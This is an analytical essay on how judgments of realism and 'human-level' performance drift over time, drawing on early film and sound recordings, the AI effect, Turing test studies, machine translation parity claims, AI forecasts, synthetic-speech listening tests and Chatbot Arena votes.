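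Some early viewers did flinch at films of trains. *It took nine tailors* (Menjou and Musselman, 1948) describes how the actor Adolphe Menjou, as a small boy in Cleveland, was badly startled by an express train on screen while the rest of the audience applauded politely. A writer for *The Sketch* who saw a Lumière train film in London in March 1896 is a better witness because they wrote about it within days. The writer and most of the front rows shifted uneasily and thought of railway accidents, and the audience then applauded until the film was shown again. The film scholar Tom Gunning, whom Loiperdinger quotes, compares the feeling to that of riding a roller coaster, where the thrill depends on knowing that you are safe.

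Early audiences could also be hard to please. In April 1896, two months after films arrived in London, Robert Paul's projector showed a blurred picture at a music hall there. The hall's owners said, in a court case reported by *The Era*, that people hissed and asked for their money back.

### Calling animated people photorealistic

*Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, released in July 2001, was the first fully computer-animated feature to attempt realistic human characters. Its synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes advertises "vivid photorealism". The Los Angeles Times' *'Final Fantasy' Sticks to Game Plan* (2001) describes the cast as "photorealistic human beings", but in the next paragraph the reviewer joked that anyone who thought them indistinguishable from real people "has been drinking too much dandelion wine".

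The reviewer could write both because "photorealistic" named a style, the opposite of cartoonish, and did not imply that viewers would be fooled. Critics' views of how well the film achieved that style depended on what they compared it with. Decent Films' *Final Fantasy* review compared it with *Toy Story 2* and *Shrek* and called it a new standard for computer animation, though "far from perfect". Gore (2001), in Film Threat, compared the characters with human actors and thought they ran and jumped almost like people but had eyes as lifeless as a mannequin's. The film also reminded Gore of the opening sequences of PlayStation games, which made it seem nothing new.

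Later opinion is harsher in places. In an undated piece on *Final Fantasy*, Popcornizer's reviewer calls a repeat viewing a trip through the "Uncanny Valley", the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human. But some reviewers had similar reservations in 2001, so the film did not simply go from looking real to looking fake. Gore complained about the eyes in the week of release, and Christian Sauve warned in his *Final Fantasy* (2001) review that month that the near miss at realism might make a viewer's mind "temporarily balk".

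Other viewers have not turned against the film. Twenty-five years after its release, Sonic Cinema's *Final Fantasy* review gave it an A-minus and admired its visual imagination. An essay at Ganriki still calls it "the first fully photorealistic CGI feature film". The film may well look worse to most people now, but a handful of reviews by people with different tastes cannot show that the average verdict has fallen. That would require the same critics, or a similar group, to judge the film both then and now.

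### The same words for each advance

Edison declared in 1878 that the faithful reproduction of sound was "practically perfected", by which he meant that a listener could make out every word. His machine recorded on tin foil, and in the same year the engineer W. H. Preece called its output, to some extent, "a burlesque or parody of the human voice". Thompson and the other sources give examples of praise like Edison's for one machine after another.

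| Year | What people were judging | Who wrote it | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | Tin-foil phonograph | Edison | "practically perfected" |
| 1890 | Coin-operated phonograph | A New York newspaper | "startling and realistic effect" |
| 1896 | Lumière train film | *The Sketch* | "a realism that seemingly defies improvement" |
| 1920 | Diamond Disc | Edison's company | "such perfect realism" |
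| 1927 | Records made with a microphone | Victor | "Vivid! Lifelike!" |
| 2001 | Computer-animated people | The film's synopsis | "vivid photorealism" |

People who called a recording or film perfectly realistic often meant that it was better than whatever came before, so their phrases should not be treated as scores on one scale. They could say this while noticing every flaw. The writer in *The Sketch* went straight on to say that the invention was in its infancy and that the enlarged pictures lost detail.

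The reasons people used these words are also unknown. A woman who called the record perfect after a tone test may have heard no difference. She may also have been polite about a free evening with a singer she would never otherwise have heard, or a reporter may have copied the sentence from the company's press sheet. As Thompson says, the individual responses of the millions who attended are lost. If ushers had collected written guesses before the lights came up, we would know how many people could tell the record from the singer. The recordings survive, though, so researchers can play them to new listeners under controlled conditions, as some have done with synthetic voices.

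## AI milestones and claims of human-level performance, looked back on

Writers on AI often complain that people treat a task as a sign of intelligence only until a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The best-known wording, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is known as Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979.

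The chess games that IBM's computer Deep Blue won in 1997 have not changed, so if people now think less of them, that is evaluation drift, though people can have a good reason for changing their minds.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Hofstadter also predicted in his book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue then beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could only play chess. Critics said it had won by brute force, without understanding the game. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes chess as a stand-in for thinking that suddenly mattered less after the match.

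Much of the evidence for what people believed before an AI milestone was recorded after it. In 2014 the technology writer Kevin Kelly listed chess among the feats that "we would have said" only a superintelligent AI could manage. The Scientific American article opens with a friend's guess that people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Both are guesses about what people used to think. Hofstadter's prediction is better evidence because it was published 18 years before Kasparov lost, though it shows only what one author thought.

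The essay *Reframing the "AI Effect"* defends the people who stopped treating chess as a test of general ability. They had assumed that playing chess really well required the many abilities humans use to play it, so they expected a great chess machine to have those abilities too, but Deep Blue didn't. On this view, people always cared about general ability, and they dropped chess because they learned it was bad evidence of that ability, not because they had changed their standard.

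People originally made the mistake of projecting human abilities onto machines. A person who plays superb chess can also follow a conversation and plan a trip, so they expected the same of a machine that played well. At least one researcher had recognized the difference before Deep Blue's match, so his view was not an attempt to belittle its result. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to give computers adult-level performance at checkers or on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

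The defence that a task needed less ability than we thought is weaker for systems that do many things. Deep Blue's critics could point out that it could only play chess, but GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam and could also write code and translate. The defence also becomes impossible to disprove if someone applies it to every success.

### Has the standard moved, or has someone corrected it?

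It helps to ask whether anyone wrote the criterion down before the result, and whether the reason for dropping it is independent of the result. Moravec's reason is independent, since it would have been just as good if Kasparov had won. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people commonly dismiss AI systems as "just computation" once they understand them. That complaint is not independent of the result, because everyone who proposed chess as a test of machine intelligence already knew that the player would be a computer.

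*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on the same problem, looks at what critics do next. It borrows the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between theories that make new, risky predictions and theories that people patch up after each failure. Astronomers who noticed that Uranus was off course calculated where an unseen planet would have to be and found Neptune there. Earlier astronomers had kept Earth at the center of the universe by adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which explained old observations but predicted nothing new.

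The essay's example from AI is François Chollet's ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills and published a test based on that definition. The best models scored around 5 percent, while people scored near the maximum. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 percent in late 2024, and harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026. The essay does not count this as moving the goalposts, because a machine could pass each version. That seems right as long as Chollet and colleagues also say what passing the old version showed. Otherwise, a series of tests whose verdict is always "not yet" would be hard to distinguish from the AI effect.

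A bet leaves less room for argument. After a social media discussion in March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI's ability to write a math paper good enough for a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded the bet.

A vague criterion leaves room for dispute even when it is written down. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built such a system. Scientific American points out that it is unclear how the panel would decide.

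### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first tried a simpler version of the Turing test, in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) described a controlled experiment in which the rates were 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people. Jones and Bergen called this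 a pass because the judges did no better than chance at telling whether GPT-4 was human. A stricter standard could have required GPT-4 to match the 67 percent rate for people.

These judges made absolute judgments, so they had to compare their partner with their own idea of how people talk. In Turing's original game the judgment is comparative, because the judge also talks to a real person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran that version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as judge. The judge messaged a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human and explained why. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

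Some models received only brief instructions and background information. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check whether judges were just guessing. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human; random guessing would give 50 percent.

| AI | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
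|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people competing with it, in both groups. Jones and Bergen had registered their main hypothesis in advance, so they could not adjust the criterion afterwards. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed overall by Turing's 70 percent figure, though not among the undergraduates alone.

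Scientific American's writer says that this result "barely made the news", but doesn't count any coverage. If so, some of the indifference was reasonable. Jones and Bergen cite critics who objected as early as 1964 that the test was too easy because human judges are fallible, and others who thought it too hard because only the machine has to deceive. The games support the first objection. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent, although Turing had wanted questions about almost any field of human endeavor. When judges explained their decisions, they mentioned style and the flow of conversation far more often than intelligence, and some took a mistake as a sign of a human. Critics who had held one of these objections all along could consistently dismiss the result in 2025, but anyone who had accepted the test until a machine passed it needed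 a new reason to do so.

The judges may also change. In 2023, people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. In 2025, neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use had a consistent effect on accuracy in both groups. If the public learns to recognize AI, a later panel could fail the same version of GPT-4.5 that passed in 2025.

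### Chinese news in English

Machine translation was given too much credit at the time, whereas the worry with chess and the Turing test is that people gave machines too little credit afterwards. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations of a test set. This is a weak definition, because a statistical test can miss a real difference.

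Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated its accuracy on a slider from 0 to 100. The best version of Microsoft's system averaged 69.0, and the professional translation averaged 68.5. Hassan and colleagues warned that a system at parity could still make errors, and that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text. They also included an older human translation of the same articles, which averaged only 62.1. If they had used that translation as the human baseline, they could have claimed that the system outperformed people.

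In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that rating single sentences hid the machine's mistakes. They asked professional translators to choose between the same human and machine translations, shown either as single sentences or as whole articles. When asked which version conveyed the Chinese better, the translators preferred the human one in 86 of 189 untied sentence comparisons (46 percent), which was not significantly different from an even split. With whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178 (58 percent). When asked which version was better English, they preferred the human one for 62 percent of sentences and 69 percent of articles.

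In one article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater has to see more than one sentence at a time to notice the inconsistency.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem. Half the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler, which could make the machine's job easier. Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language researchers rank translations of the sentences, shown in their original order with the neighboring sentences visible. They converted the rankings to scores using TrueSkill, a rating method where higher is better.

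On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's scored 1.20. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation scored 0.77, but the difference was not significant. For the Chinese originals, the professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's, while the researchers rated it 0.38 points higher.

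Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's crowd ratings. When they kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher, even though the raters were not professionals and saw each sentence without its context. The parity claim was therefore fragile even under Microsoft's own procedure.

The re-evaluations have weaknesses too. Toral and colleagues had only five raters, and even the two professionals agreed with each other only modestly. Läubli and colleagues said they had assumed from the start that the human translation was better. Yet Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors and omissions in it and suspected that it was produced by an inexperienced translator or by someone editing machine output.

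Both teams changed the rules after a machine had done well, but their reasons did not depend on who had won. People read news as whole articles, and Google researchers had already noted in 2016 that raters did not always fully understand sentences shown without context. The field also kept the stricter rules when machines began to win under them, which is a better sign that the teams were not moving the goalposts.

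### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now uses whole documents, professional annotators and texts originally written in the source language. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) also chose harder texts where they could, as they report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Of the 15 language pairs with a human translation, the human translation finished in the top group in only 6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in 10. The table shows average ratings out of 100, which are comparable only within a row.

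| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The Maasai row is a reason to be careful with the word "parity". The machine narrowly won, but the raters thought both translations were terrible. The raters also agreed very little with one another, so their ratings may be unreliable.

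In WMT's 2023 contest, the human translation from Chinese to English, the direction of the 2018 claim, ranked 12th of 16. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, report that annotators found at least one error in 87 percent of that translation's segments, so its poor quality may explain the rank. But the trend extends beyond this translation. Kim and colleagues found that a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Kocmi and colleagues caution that WMT's human translations are done by professionals but aren't necessarily checked as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn legal translation.

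Translation systems still make errors that a careful human translator would not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading models mistranslate. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for the nurses, although holders of a men's record must be men.

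This is compatible with machines winning at WMT, because contributors looked for sentences that models get wrong. Zouhar and colleagues say that their collection does not estimate the quality a typical user gets. They also note that the public still sees machine translation as unreliable, and suggest that a single serious failure may destroy a user's trust. If so, average quality could pass the human level years before most people believe it has.

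### Checking memory against old forecasts

Dated forecasts show what people expected of AI before hindsight could convince them that they had seen its achievements coming. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Overestimates came mostly from the heads of AI companies and were small.

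Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, expected faster AI progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 53 percent by the end of 2025.

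The largest forecasting error was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd counts one of the seven as solved in September 2026. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with the company's AI solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20. The survey records what experts expected two years earlier, so it can be used to check later claims that such proofs were always going to be easy for computers. It can't settle whether a proof shows intelligence, because the forecasts were about timing.

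Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, and raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. Yet their scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Todd notes that it had that company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

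Todd's explanation for underestimating the pace of progress resembles anchoring on an old reference point. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as a small step, although on the curve that scores were following it was as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Todd reports correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts afterward.

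## Listening tests that rated old synthetic voices again

Speech researchers can check old ratings more directly than forecasters can, because they have kept both the recordings and the listeners' scores. They can play a synthetic voice from 2013 to new listeners and see whether it gets the same score. The recording is the same, so any change must come from the listeners or from how the researchers ran the test.

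### The mean opinion score

Most of these scores are mean opinion scores, or MOS. Listeners hear one sample at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), as *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) explains. A system's score is the average of these ratings over many sentences and listeners.

Each rating is an absolute judgment, but contrast with the samples a listener has just heard can still affect it.

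Suppose a hospital is choosing a voice for its phone line, and one vendor advertises a score of 4.3 and another 4.0. If the first vendor tested its voice among robotic ones and the second among human recordings, the hospital could easily pick the worse voice. The speech researcher Erica Cooper (2025) warns in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* that even scientists cannot merge the ratings from separate MOS tests into one dataset, because each test has its own biases. A typical research paper tests only 5 to 10 systems, mostly variants of the one it proposes, so the same voice could be rated alongside very different voices from one paper to the next.

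### 187 voices in one test

Two contests have produced a large public collection of old synthetic voices. In the Blizzard Challenge, which began in 2005, teams build voices from the same data and listeners rate the results. The Voice Conversion Challenge, which began in 2016, does the same for software that makes one speaker sound like another.

In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) took samples from both contests and from ESPnet-TTS, an open-source toolkit. The samples spanned more than a decade and came from 187 systems, including some human recordings counted as systems. Each of 304 listeners rated one sample from every system.

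Within each contest, the new scores correlated strongly with the original ones, but scores can correlate strongly even when their overall level has changed. For example, if three voices fall from 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0 to 3.2, 2.2 and 1.2, the correlation is perfect, although every voice has lost 0.8 points.

The new listeners were Japanese, so a change in the level of ratings could reflect the different listeners rather than the passage of time. The strong correlations are also partly due to the wide range of quality. Almost anyone can hear that a crude early voice is worse than a human recording, and a few such easy cases raise a correlation. They are weak evidence of whether systems of similar quality would keep their order.

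### Old voices beside modern ones

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) chose three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, the best example of each older way of producing speech. They added four modern neural network systems and asked new listeners to rate how natural the voices sounded.

Listeners rated the modern systems above the old ones but still found them less natural than a human voice. The three old systems ranked in the same order as in 2013 but scored a full point lower, which is the difference between "good" and "fair" on the five-point scale. Le Maguer and colleagues concluded that researchers should generally not report MOS as an absolute value, even though the inventors of the rating scale called it absolute.

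The new test also found no statistically significant difference between two old voices whose ratings had differed significantly in 2013. Listeners who save the top of the scale for modern voices have less of the scale left to distinguish the old ones from each other.

The same three researchers followed this up in a 2024 paper, *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, which reports four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 contest. Scores were sensitive to the presence of both better and worse systems, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the Irish research center where Le Maguer and Harte worked. The recordings and ratings are publicly available in *Submissions and listening test results from previous Blizzard Challenges*, CSTR's archive at the University of Edinburgh.

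### Zooming in on the best systems

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale regardless of how much the voices differ in quality. This is called range-equalizing bias, and it is close to what Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) set out to measure the bias by removing the worst voices from a test and seeing what happened to the ratings of the rest, in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*.

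The researchers started with the 187 systems from 2021 and kept the top 93, then the top 46, 23 and 11, by 2021 score. They ran a new listening test for each of these groups, with 200 native English speakers in all. Nobody took part more than once, so no listener in the smaller tests had heard the weaker systems in an earlier session. Each person rated 176 to 186 samples. Tests with fewer systems included more samples from each, which kept the sessions about equally long.

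| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop from 2021 score | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (2021 test) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

The largest drop, 1.28 points, went to system G from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, which came last among the final 11. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain it, because if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 304 independent ratings should be off by only about 0.06. Scores fell most for the systems near the bottom of each test, while scores near the top barely changed and a few rose. The biggest gain was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader.

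That reader was human, as were five of the top 11 "systems". The instructions told listeners that every voice was computer-generated, so the six artificial voices in the last test were rated alongside human voices that weren't identified as human.

In 2021 no sample from the top 11 received a rating of 1, but many did when listeners heard only those 11. Listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, rather than spreading their ratings evenly over the scale, although they had heard none of the bad voices that would have made these sound good by comparison. Cooper and Yamagishi take this to mean that listeners keep some absolute sense of quality. Listeners presumably arrive with years of experience of human speech and talking machines, which one session does not erase.

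The last column of the table shows a benefit of narrower tests, which found more significant differences among the top 11 systems. The full test found a significant difference in only two of the 55 possible pairs, while the test of 23 systems found differences in 25. More ratings per system may explain some of the later increases, but not the first one, because the test of 93 systems found 11 differences with fewer than half as many ratings per system as in 2021.

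The order of the best systems was always less certain than the 2021 correlations might suggest. For the top 11, the rank correlation with the 2021 scores was 0.83 in the test of 93 systems but 0.31 in the test of 11. The two pairs that differed clearly in 2021 kept their order, and the systems that swapped places had 2021 scores too close to rank reliably. The order from the test of 11 is also uncertain because that test had 24 listeners. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier reanalysis of the 2013 Blizzard ratings in which the significant differences became stable only with 30.

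### Tacotron 2's falling scores

Cooper and Yamagishi end with the published scores of Google's speech system Tacotron 2. It scored 4.53 in the original 2018 paper, which described its quality as close to natural human speech. It then scored 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Plotting these scores would make the system appear to have gone from excellent to mediocre in four years.

Cooper and Yamagishi offer this as an illustration and warn that comparing the scores directly is "not at all valid". The tests used different listeners and sentences, and the voices called Tacotron 2 differed in their training data, settings and vocoders, the components that turn a system's output into sound. The fall from 4.53 to 3.01 therefore doesn't measure evaluation drift. It does fit a plausible explanation, that researchers keep comparing Tacotron 2 with newer systems and so unintentionally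 limit their tests to the top of the quality range.

Readers often cannot tell how much the procedures differed. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from two speech conferences in 2021 and 2022. Most did not report the scale's labels, the size of its steps or the instructions to listeners. Many also left unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. A clear voice with an odd rhythm could score well on overall quality but badly on naturalness.

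### The other samples or the passing years?

An old voice can get a lower rating in a later test because of the other samples in the session, or because people have changed since the first test, for example by talking to better machines at home. The experiments vary the samples, and most cannot isolate the change in people. The other samples differed in every comparison below, but other conditions often differed too.

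| Comparison | Same recordings? | Time between tests | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Blizzard scores and Le Maguer and colleagues' first test | Yes | About nine years | New group |
| Original contest scores and the 2021 test | Yes | Up to more than a decade | New group, all Japanese |
| The 2021 test and the 2023 paper's tests | Yes | About two years | Japanese, then native English speakers |
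| The 2023 paper's four tests with one another | Yes | Little or none | Native English speakers throughout |
| Published Tacotron 2 scores | No | Up to four years | Different each time |

The four tests in the 2023 paper give the cleanest comparison because they used the same kind of listener and the same instructions. System G scored 0.89 points below its 2021 score in the test of 23 systems and 1.28 points below it in the test of 11. Removing the 12 weakest systems therefore lowered its score by about 0.4 points, independent of the passage of time. The rest of the drop since 2021 is harder to attribute to a single cause, because native English speakers may notice faults in English speech that Japanese listeners miss.

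The cause of the full-point drop in the 2013 voices' ratings is even less clear. The modern voices could have caused all of it, and the 2023 results show that changing the other voices in a test can have a large effect. But listeners who had spent years with talking phones might have rated the old voices lower even without modern voices in the session. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) states that listeners' expectations shift over time and cites Le Maguer and colleagues' 2022 paper for it. That is a reasonable guess, but the 2022 experiment cannot confirm it because the year and the other voices changed together.

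The listeners evidently still bring some absolute standard of quality to the test, which makes long-term change more believable because that standard could have risen. If they judged only by the samples in front of them, nothing they had heard in the past decade could affect their ratings.

To test whether listeners have changed, researchers could replay a complete old session, with the same systems, sentences and instructions, to people as similar as possible to the original listeners. A lower score would suggest that they have. Researchers would also need to account for playback equipment, because a person using good headphones in 2026 might hear a hiss that was inaudible on a laptop speaker in 2013.

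### Telling the best voices apart

The best synthetic voices now all score about the same, a different problem that has become more pressing as synthetic speech has improved. Bailly, André and colleagues (2025), in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, point to the latest Blizzard Challenge, among other evidence. Current voices are indistinguishable from human recordings when listeners rate isolated sentences on a single scale, but listeners still find weaknesses in the synthetic ones when they closely compare versions of the same sentence. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of synthetic speech, calls this a ceiling effect and adds that scores near the ceiling depend more on listeners' biases and preferences.

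This is consistent with range-equalizing bias, the tendency of listeners to spread their ratings over the whole scale. They do so only partially, as the 2023 ratings showed, so they won't necessarily separate every set of voices. The spread also depends on what else is in the test, and one very poor sample may be enough to push all the good ones together at the top.

Lechler and Balić found such crowding with codecs, the software that compresses speech for calls. Listeners rated four high-quality codecs from 1 to 5, and their ratings did not distinguish any codec from the one closest to it in quality. Tests that included a clean reference recording detected more of the differences. The rating sessions included a deliberately bad sample to check that listeners were paying attention, and this sample may have made the crowding worse. Codecs alter real speech rather than create it, so the result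 applies to synthetic voices only by analogy.

Researchers can switch to comparative judgments. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes a common version in which listeners hear samples A and B and rate A from −3 (much worse than B) to +3 (much better). Cooper agrees that such tests discriminate better, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Comparing every pair on a single sentence takes 55 comparisons for 11 systems and 17,391 for 187 systems.

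A synthetic voice can beat human recordings in a comparison and still be taken for human less often than a real speaker. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) played single recordings to native speakers of American English and asked whether a person or a machine was talking. StyleTTS2's developers had reported that listeners preferred their system to human recordings by 0.28 on the scale from −3 to +3. On recordings from the same collection, these listeners took StyleTTS2 for a human 61 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the real speaker.

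They then tested voices on livelier conversational speech and also had people rate quality by scoring several versions of a sentence from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results.

| Voice | Quality rating | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 85.4 | 71% |
| Human recordings | 74.8 | 71% |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 80.4 | 70% |
| F5-TTS (open-source) | 70.8 | 50% |
| XTTS (open-source) | 76.6 | 42% |

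XTTS got a slightly higher quality rating than the human recordings, yet most listeners could tell that it was a machine. When listeners in a smaller test explained such decisions, their most common complaint about open-source systems was a "digital" voice quality. Varadhan and colleagues suspect that quality ratings reward a voice for resembling the reference recording. That cannot be the whole explanation, because three artificial voices outscored the human recordings, which match the reference most closely.

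Listeners judged the real people to be human only 71 percent of the time, and the two commercial voices roughly matched that baseline. Varadhan and colleagues warn that some popular test collections contain monotonous readings, which are easy to match. A developer who picks a dull human reader can therefore claim human-level speech sooner. As with the Turing test, later listeners may also answer differently once they are used to cloned voices.

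Developers increasingly use software to predict MOS without paying listeners, but the software also performs poorly on the same voices. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which teams tried to predict the ratings from Cooper and Yamagishi's zoomed-in tests. Several teams beat the organizers' baseline, but accuracy was much lower than on the original ratings. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) reports that two widely used predictors' rankings of current systems matched human rankings only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.25. The strong systems' automatic scores were within about 2 percent of each other, so a predictor's bias could easily outweigh the real differences.

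Cooper describes one remedy, in which researchers used old ratings to train a predictor on which of two samples the same listener had rated higher, ignoring the scores themselves. This predictor did better than a standard MOS predictor and was less affected by range-equalizing bias, so the researchers could combine ratings from several tests.

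## Blind votes on chatbots that did not change

Most of the speech tests could not separate a change in the listeners from the effect of the other voices in the session. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots without knowing their names, provides a better test. For more than a year, visitors kept judging many of the same chatbots while the underlying models stayed fixed.

Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters became much more likely to reject both answers. But in the 2024 votes, those who chose an answer picked the stronger chatbot about as often at the end as at the start.

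### Four buttons, two kinds of verdict

A visitor to Arena types a question and receives answers from two anonymous chatbots. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the chatbots, "tie", or "both are bad". The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote, so their reputations should not affect it.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they had the site's users pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because they thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply the same grading standard. The "both are bad" button brings the problem back, because it calls for an absolute judgment. LMSYS, the research organization that ran the site at the time, added this button on April 29, 2023, two days before the start of Chen and colleagues' analysis.

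They also had to make sure that each chatbot stayed the same, because a chatbot can change while keeping its name. Until late 2023, Arena's operators pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When they separated the votes, the March version had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The June version may have been worse, but the operators also suspected that users' questions or voting habits had changed over the summer. They put the March version back on the site to collect new votes.

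Chen and colleagues therefore used only frozen models, whose weights do not change. Of the 129 models on the site, 33 were dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 had openly published weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. The researchers excluded the other 23, including gemini-pro, because the model behind the name could change. In about 70 percent of the blind votes, both models were frozen, and these votes covered 2,231 different pairs.

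### Comparing each pair with itself

Arena's operators constantly add and retire models, so the overall share of "both are bad" votes can hide a change in how voters judge. Suppose the site had only two pairs of models. In the first month, voters reject both answers in 20 percent of 800 votes on a weak pair and 10 percent of 200 votes on a strong pair. A year later, they reject both in 34 percent of 200 votes on the weak pair and 14 percent of 800 votes on the strong pair. Voters have become harsher on both pairs, but the overall share is 18 percent both times.

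Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each pair only with itself at other times. Their regression is

BothBad = α_p + β × months + γx + ε.

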